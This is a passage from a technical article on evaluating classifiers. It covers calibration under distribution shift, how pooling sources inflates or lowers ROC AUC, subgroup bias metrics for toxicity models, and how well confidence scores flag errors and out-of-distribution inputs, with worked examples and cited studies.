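A $T$ above 1 makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it can shift all the probabilities up or down. Neither method changes the order of the scores as long as it multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, so ROC AUC can't show whether the correction worked. Afrin and Shihab instead used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). A lower score is better.

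| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from 16 labels on the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 labels on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Class-frequency correction, no labels from the new task | +0.023 | 49% |

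Using sixteen labels from the new task gave the best result, though temperature scaling fitted on other tasks came close. The class-frequency correction, which estimated the new frequency from unlabelled scores, had worked in a simulation of pure label shift but gave no reliable benefit on the real tasks. This suggests that the tasks differed in more than how often answers were correct.

These improvements start from a very poor baseline. The uncorrected judges, small open-weight models, had an average Brier score of 0.414, while always answering "50%" would score 0.25. The best correction brought the average down to about 0.243, barely better than that constant answer. The judges' average ROC AUC was 0.61, so their scores contained little information for any correction to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only large commercial model in the study, started at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on other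 tasks made its score 0.052 worse, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount.

No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels or further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical tasks whose questions and scores look identical, although 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, any method must give the same probability for both, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

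Models that reason before answering can also lose calibration when the data change. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the proposed method was well calibrated in-distribution but did worse than the models' raw token probabilities on different maths tasks. A version with an additional learned step was more reliable.

Better probabilities don't necessarily lead to better decisions. When Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a probability of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below that threshold, which reduced the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss per decision from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling, by contrast, can't change any decision made at that threshold, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the value of $T$.

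*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports an extreme case of a misplaced threshold. A small classifier uses a video-language model's internal activations to predict whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer. On an external benchmark, the classifier's accuracy was 13.8% at the original threshold and 86.8% at a threshold chosen using the benchmark's labels. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies rose from between 0.10 and 0.14 to 0.81. The two accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if the classifier gave nearly every example one answer at the first threshold and the opposite answer at the second. The higher accuracy may therefore be due more to one answer being common in the benchmark than to the classifier ranking examples well.

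### How pooling inflates ROC AUC

Suppose a test set combines two sources. Source A has 90 positives and 10 negatives, and source B has 10 positives and 90 negatives. A model gives every example from A a score of 1 and every example from B a score of 0. Within either source, every positive-negative pair is tied, so the ROC AUC is 0.50. Pooling the sources gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, of which the model ranks 8,100 correctly and ties 1,800. Counting each tie as half, the pooled ROC AUC is 0.90, even though the model can't separate positives from negatives within either source.

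| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| A | A | 900 | 450 (ties) |
| B | B | 900 | 450 (ties) |
| B | A | 100 | 0 |

The total is 9,000 out of 10,000, so the pooled ROC AUC is 0.90, even though the score depends only on each example's source.

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give a general formula that an evaluator can apply before training any model. With $P_k$ positives and $N_k$ negatives in source $k$, $p_k$ for its share of positives, and $P$ and $N$ for the totals,

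$$\text{AUC}_{\text{source}}=\frac{1}{PN}\left(\sum_{p_j>p_k}P_jN_k+\frac12\sum_{p_j=p_k}P_jN_k\right).$$

In five collections of speech recordings, the share of speakers with depression ranged from 11% to 52%. Predicting depression from the collection alone gives a ROC AUC of 0.697. Classifiers trained on six kinds of speech features scored between 0.63 and 0.73 in pooled cross-validation, but only 0.43 to 0.48 when tested on a collection left out of training.

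To check the cause, Polak and colleagues discarded speakers until 19% of those in every collection had depression. For one pretrained speech model, the gap between the pooled and left-out scores fell from 0.21 to 0.02 (interval about ±0.09). Discarding the same number of speakers without changing the share with depression in each collection left the gap at 0.21. They warn against subtracting the formula's value from a model's score, because that value measures how useful the shortcut could be, not how much a model uses it.

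The chest X-ray model that learned to recognise hospitals comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study combined scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did.

| Test | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled, hospital identity only | 0.861 |
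| Both hospitals pooled, trained model | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only, same model | 0.805 |
| NIH only, same model | 0.733 |
| New hospital network in Indiana, same model | 0.815 |

Nearly all of the apparent drop from 0.931 to 0.815 at the new hospitals comes from comparing a pooled score with a single-source score. The model did no better within the individual hospitals it was trained on.

Pooling can also make the model itself worse. Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall share of pneumonia cases but varied the rate at each hospital. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the model scored higher on pooled data but lower on data from Indiana than when the rates were equal.

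Pooling can lower ROC AUC too. Suppose a model ranks perfectly within each of two equally large sources, A and B, both half positive, but scores every example in B higher than any in A. Every positive from A then ranks below every negative from B, and the pooled ROC AUC is 0.75. A second model with a ROC AUC of 0.80 both within and across the sources has a higher pooled ROC AUC, even though it is worse within each source.

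Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher ROC AUC on every task but the lower pooled ROC AUC for some mixture of the tasks. Adjusting each method's scores to have similar distributions on every task removed all 66 reversals. Pooled ROC AUC is the right measure if a user will rank cases from all sources together, and within-source ROC AUC is right if each source gets its own ranking or threshold.

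### Subgroup AUCs for toxic comments

A classifier for toxic comments usually has one threshold for everyone, so an evaluator needs to know how each group's scores compare with the rest. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, split ROC AUC according to which comments mention a particular identity:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity. A low value means that the model can't tell them apart within the group.
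- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that do not. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the identity with harmless comments that do not. A low value warns of missed toxic comments.

They tested two versions of Google Jigsaw's Perspective on 77,000 simple sentences made from templates. For the later version, the developers added training data to balance how often certain identity words appeared in toxic comments. Each cell gives the earlier version's score, then the later one's.

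| Word | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| gay | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| lesbian | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| straight | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.98 |

The earlier version had a nearly perfect subgroup AUC on sentences with "homosexual", but its BPSN AUC was 0.43. This means that a harmless sentence with the word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it in about 57% of pairs. Any threshold that caught most toxic sentences would also have flagged many harmless ones with "homosexual".

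Even these AUCs are unaffected by score changes too small to put harmless sentences above toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues therefore also compared harmless sentences with each other. In the later version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" still scored higher than one without it about 95% of the time. This difference matters when the threshold is low enough to fall among the harmless sentences' scores.

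On real comments labelled by human raters, the scores were lower and varied more between identities, and the later version improved mainly on short comments. The shortcut may have come from an imbalance in the data, since raters judged 8% of all comments toxic but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality.

### What to report

A report on a classifier should give its threshold and explain how the developers chose it, including which data they used and whether they had labels from the new source. Reusing a threshold on new data is risky even when the data come from the same corpus, as DistilBERT's false alarms on new topics showed.

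The true and false positive rates at that threshold should appear separately for each source and group. A reader can then calculate precision for any class frequency, if the rates stay the same. Comparing ROC AUC between groups is not a substitute because it can miss differences in these rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found a statistically significant difference between patient groups in 36 of 49 comparisons of true or false positive rates, but in only 1 of 34 comparisons of ROC AUC.

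If anyone will use the scores as probabilities, the report also needs to compare predicted and observed frequencies for each source. When sources are pooled, overestimates at one can cancel underestimates at another. Zech and colleagues plotted calibration separately for each combination of training and test hospital. The slopes, which would be 1 for a well-calibrated model, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4.

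Every figure for a small group needs a confidence interval. If a model catches 18 of a group's 20 positives, its true positive rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. The number of positives can be small even in a large sample. The pneumonia study included 3,807 scans from Indiana, but only 39 showed pneumonia, so the interval around the ROC AUC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

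## Whether a model can flag its own errors and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that loses accuracy on new data can still be useful if it passes doubtful cases to a person. To do this, it needs a score that is lower for those cases, and researchers usually evaluate such scores with ROC AUC too. In error detection, ROC AUC measures how well the score separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than classes such as spam and legitimate email. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, it measures how well the score separates inputs like the training data from inputs that come from elsewhere.

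Both tasks differ from being right on new data. Suppose a cow and camel classifier answers "cow" to three photos.

| Photo | Is "cow" wrong? | Is the input new? |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred camel from the usual source | yes | no |
| Clear cow from a new country | no | yes |
| Zebra | yes, and so is "camel" | yes |

A perfect error detector flags the camel and the zebra, while a perfect OOD detector flags the zebra and the cow, even though the classifier was right about the cow.

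### The highest class probability

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used one simple score to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs. A neural classifier usually converts its outputs into class probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the highest of these probabilities. If a sentiment classifier gives "positive" 0.74 and "negative" 0.26, the score is 0.74. The table shows the ROC AUC of this score for three language tasks.

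| Classifier | Right or wrong answer? | Familiar or new input? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDb film reviews | 0.82 | 0.95 (product reviews) |
| Subject of newsgroup posts | 0.89 | 0.75 (five subjects left out of training) |
| Parts of speech in the Wall Street Journal | 0.96 | 0.80 (tweets), 0.61 (weblogs) |

The part-of-speech tagger was the best of the three at detecting its own errors but the worst at detecting OOD inputs. It gave its predictions on weblog words an average probability of 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that weblogs are closer in style to news than tweets are, so the tagger may have tagged most of those words correctly.

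The score can also rank inputs well while being badly calibrated. A network trained on handwritten digits assigned its predictions on random noise an average probability of 91%. The ROC AUC for telling noise from digits was still 0.90, because real digits usually scored higher.

### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence $\kappa$ is above a threshold $\theta$. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, describe the result with two numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those:

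$$\text{coverage}=P(\kappa>\theta),\qquad \text{selective risk}=P(\text{wrong}\mid\kappa>\theta).$$

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold. Suppose model 1 answers ten questions, listed from its most to its least confident answer, and gets the seventh and tenth wrong. Model 2 has the same confidence scores and answers, except that it gets the tenth right.

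| Questions answered | Coverage | Model 1's error rate | Model 2's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| First 7 | 70% | 14% | 14% |
| First 9 | 90% | 11% | 11% |
| All 10 | 100% | 20% | 10% |

Model 2 is at least as good as model 1 at every coverage, but its error-detection ROC AUC is lower. Model 1 has 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, which make 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14 of those pairs, for a ROC AUC of 0.875. Model 2 has 9 right answers and 1 wrong one, and 6 of its 9 pairs are in the right order, for a ROC AUC of 0.67. Model 2 scores lower because it corrects the error that was easiest to detect, so its one remaining error is the hard one.

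*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) explains that comparing two models' error-detection scores is invalid because each model makes its own mistakes, so each score comes from a different classification problem. Comparisons of out-of-distribution detection are often valid, because which inputs are new does not depend on the model's answers.

Galil and colleagues disagree, as do Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) in *PredictaBoard*. They consider ROC AUC suitable for comparing models with different accuracies, since an uninformative confidence score always gets 0.5 and a perfect one always gets 1. In an example from Galil and colleagues, model A predicts stock movements with 95% accuracy and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is only 40% accurate, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.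 A's ROC AUC is 0.5 and B's is 1, which correctly reflects that an investor could avoid every mistake by acting only on B's predictions with 0.6 confidence.

However, B can do this for only 40% of stocks. If it answers for more than about 42%, its error rate exceeds A's 5%. ROC AUC is therefore a fair way to compare how informative two systems' confidence scores are, but it isn't enough to choose between the systems. For that choice, Galil and colleagues recommend comparing the largest coverage at which each model reaches the required accuracy. Among the 523 image classifiers they tested, EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM but could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% whenever it classified less than half of the images.

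### Error detection in language models

Language models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how well their confidence identifies errors. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had three small models grade students' work and state their confidence. All three were between 88% and 92% accurate, but their ROC AUCs for detecting errors were 0.86 for Claude Haiku, 0.76 for GPT Nano and 0.68 for Gemini Lite. Gemini Lite gave only three different confidence values, nearly all close to 1.

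*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports ROC AUC and the results at a fixed threshold. Each of six models answered about 1,270 questions and gave a probability for the option it chose.

| Model | Error-detection ROC AUC | Answers with a probability of at least 90% | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 69% | 1.7% |
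| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 77% | 2.7% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 82% | 7.4% |
| Clef | 0.865 | 65% | 3.4% |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 80% | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 16% | 3.0% |

Mercury Decide and Clef have the same ROC AUC, but a doctor who trusted every answer given with more than 90% confidence would see more than twice the error rate with Mercury Decide. Kev 4B has the lowest ROC AUC but one of the lower error rates, because it was rarely that confident. Its 3.0% error rate is based on only six errors, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

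Uncertainty scores may be less reliable at flagging errors when the data change. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) tested text classifiers that withhold their most uncertain predictions. The benefit of withholding them was smaller and less stable on text from other sources, including two additional languages.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open-weight language models write programs and then judge whether their own programs were correct. They tried to predict which of these judgments were right. One predictor was a probe, a logistic regression on the model's internal activations. They trained it on competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench and tested it on practical tasks from BigCodeBench that use software libraries.

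| Model | Trained and tested on LiveCodeBench | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | Trained and tested on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 |

Both transferred probes fell slightly below chance on BigCodeBench, but for different reasons. For gpt-oss-20b, even a probe trained on BigCodeBench did no better than chance, so most of the fall comes from the target being harder to predict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on BigCodeBench did find a signal, which the transferred probe did not detect.

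ROC AUC fell less when the programming language changed. When Campos and colleagues trained the Qwen3-Coder probe on programs in one language and tested it on another, its ROC AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. They then restricted a probe to six directions in the activations that control the verdict. They found these directions by copying part of the activations from one input into another and checking whether the verdict changed accordingly. The restricted probe's ROC AUC fell only from 0.76 to 0.73, but it had no reliable advantage over the unrestricted probe for gpt-oss-20b or between benchmarks. Most of its advantage came from identifying problems on which the verdicts were unreliable. Among programs for the same problem, the Qwen3-Coder probes had a ROC AUC of only about 0.62.

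### Doubt and novelty come apart

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 OOD detectors on 56 image classifiers. The classifiers were all ResNet-50s trained on the same images, but their developers had used different training methods. The OOD images showed things outside the classifiers' categories, like the zebra. The table gives ROC AUCs for three of the detectors.

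| Score | Right against wrong answers | New inputs against familiar ones the model got right | New inputs against familiar ones it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| KNN: distance to the nearest training examples | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM: statistics from the network's intermediate layers | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM detects new inputs well, but its scores contain no information about errors on familiar ones. The highest class probability helps find errors, but it often doesn't distinguish a familiar image the model misclassified from a new one. Someone who needs to know why the model is unsure, for instance to choose between getting a second opinion and adding a new category, therefore needs more than one score.

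Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this confusion is built into the usual methods. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is new, the odds that an input $x$ is new are

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{familiar}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{familiar}}$ give how common $x$ is in each source. A classifier estimates something else, namely which label fits $x$ if $x$ is familiar. A familiar image that shows two objects can make the label uncertain, and a dog can look confidently like a truck to a network trained only on cars and trucks.

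Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the training data has a related weakness, because training doesn't require a network to learn features beyond those that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It represented dogs almost exactly as it did cats, and a standard distance score detected the dogs with a ROC AUC of only 0.54.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data would not be enough to identify unfamiliar inputs. In one example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally common in the familiar data, but 2 is about 7 times as common in the new data as in the familiar data, while −2 is about 400 times rarer. Deciding which value is stronger evidence of novelty therefore requires some knowledge of the new source.

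The argument rules out a general guarantee, but detection can still be useful in particular cases. New inputs often produce uncertain labels or unusual features, which is why the scores in the table above are far better than chance.

### Letting 95% of familiar inputs through

Studies of out-of-distribution detection often report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Li and colleagues count familiar inputs as the positives, so they set the threshold to pass 95% of familiar inputs and measure the share of new inputs that also pass. If 60 of 200 new inputs pass, the rate is 30%. A lower rate is better, and a random score would give 95%. If a study counts new inputs as the positives instead, the same name refers to the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the new ones.

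Li and colleagues applied this to BART, a pretrained language model, after it was trained on MNLI. When they used the highest class probability to identify unfamiliar inputs, 95.6% of SNLI pairs passed as familiar, which is no better than chance. For QNLI, a dataset adapted from questions about Wikipedia, 82.6% of pairs passed as familiar.

Whether the SNLI result is a fault depends on the purpose, because a robust NLI model should answer SNLI pairs correctly rather than reject them. Li and colleagues make this point themselves. When they trained an image classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures, it got better at detecting most new categories, but its accuracy on familiar categories in changed conditions fell by more than 10%.

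### Better classifiers are not always better detectors

Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers are also better at out-of-distribution detection. Krumpl and colleagues found this relationship only among models with accuracy up to 76.2%, that of the standard ResNet-50. Below that level, the rank correlation between in-distribution accuracy and the ROC AUC for out-of-distribution detection was 0.38, and above it the correlation was −0.08.

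The rise comes mostly from models trained to resist adversarial attacks. Such training lowers accuracy, so the rise may partly reflect the training itself. The decline was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct, two detectors that adjust the network's activations, and negligible for GRAM. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training techniques such as blending images, which raise accuracy but compress the features that many detectors depend on.

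Li and colleagues compared 54 classifiers with various architectures. Detection of unfamiliar images improved almost in step with accuracy up to about 75% and varied more above that. Some of the best results came from models pretrained partly on images from the same collection as the test images meant to be unfamiliar, so those images were not really new to them.

The test sets can be faulty too. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger describe images that are labeled OOD but belong to a training class, such as a hayfield when "hay" is one of the classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong. To avoid this problem, they photographed 3.1 million small objects in an industrial sorting machine. They found that detection remained unreliable even for inputs very different from the training classes.

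### Recognising the benchmark instead of novelty

Some developers fit a detector to examples from an OOD dataset, then test it on other examples from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared this with leaving the whole dataset out of the fitting, as in leave-one-dataset-out testing. The table gives the ROC AUC of increasingly flexible detectors on two image benchmarks.

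| What the detector fits to OOD data | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, left-out dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, left-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One constant, chosen on a separate validation dataset | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| A weight for every feature | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

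A detector that fits a weight for every feature appears to gain about 10 points on ImageNet, but only 2.5 of those points remain on a left-out dataset. On CIFAR-100, it appears to be 14 points better than a detector with no fitted parameters, but it is 6 points worse on a left-out dataset.

To find the cause, Lee and Kang gave detectors the distances from each image to the centre of every class. In one version they sorted the distances by size, which removes the information about which class each belongs to. On ImageNet, leaving out the OOD dataset lowered performance by 3.1 points with sorted distances and 8.3 with unsorted ones, although both versions contained the same distances. Apparently, a detector can learn to recognise an OOD dataset by which classes it resembles.

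For linear detectors, they derived a formula for the loss, measured on a scale of how far apart the two groups' scores lie:

$$\text{loss}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

$\Delta_t$ is the average shift from the familiar data to OOD dataset $t$, and $\theta_t$ is the angle between that shift and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. If every new dataset differed from the familiar data in the same direction, the loss would be zero. The formula's predictions correlated with the measured losses on ImageNet at about 0.97, so developers can use the formula to estimate how much of a detector's gain is specific to the datasets they already have.
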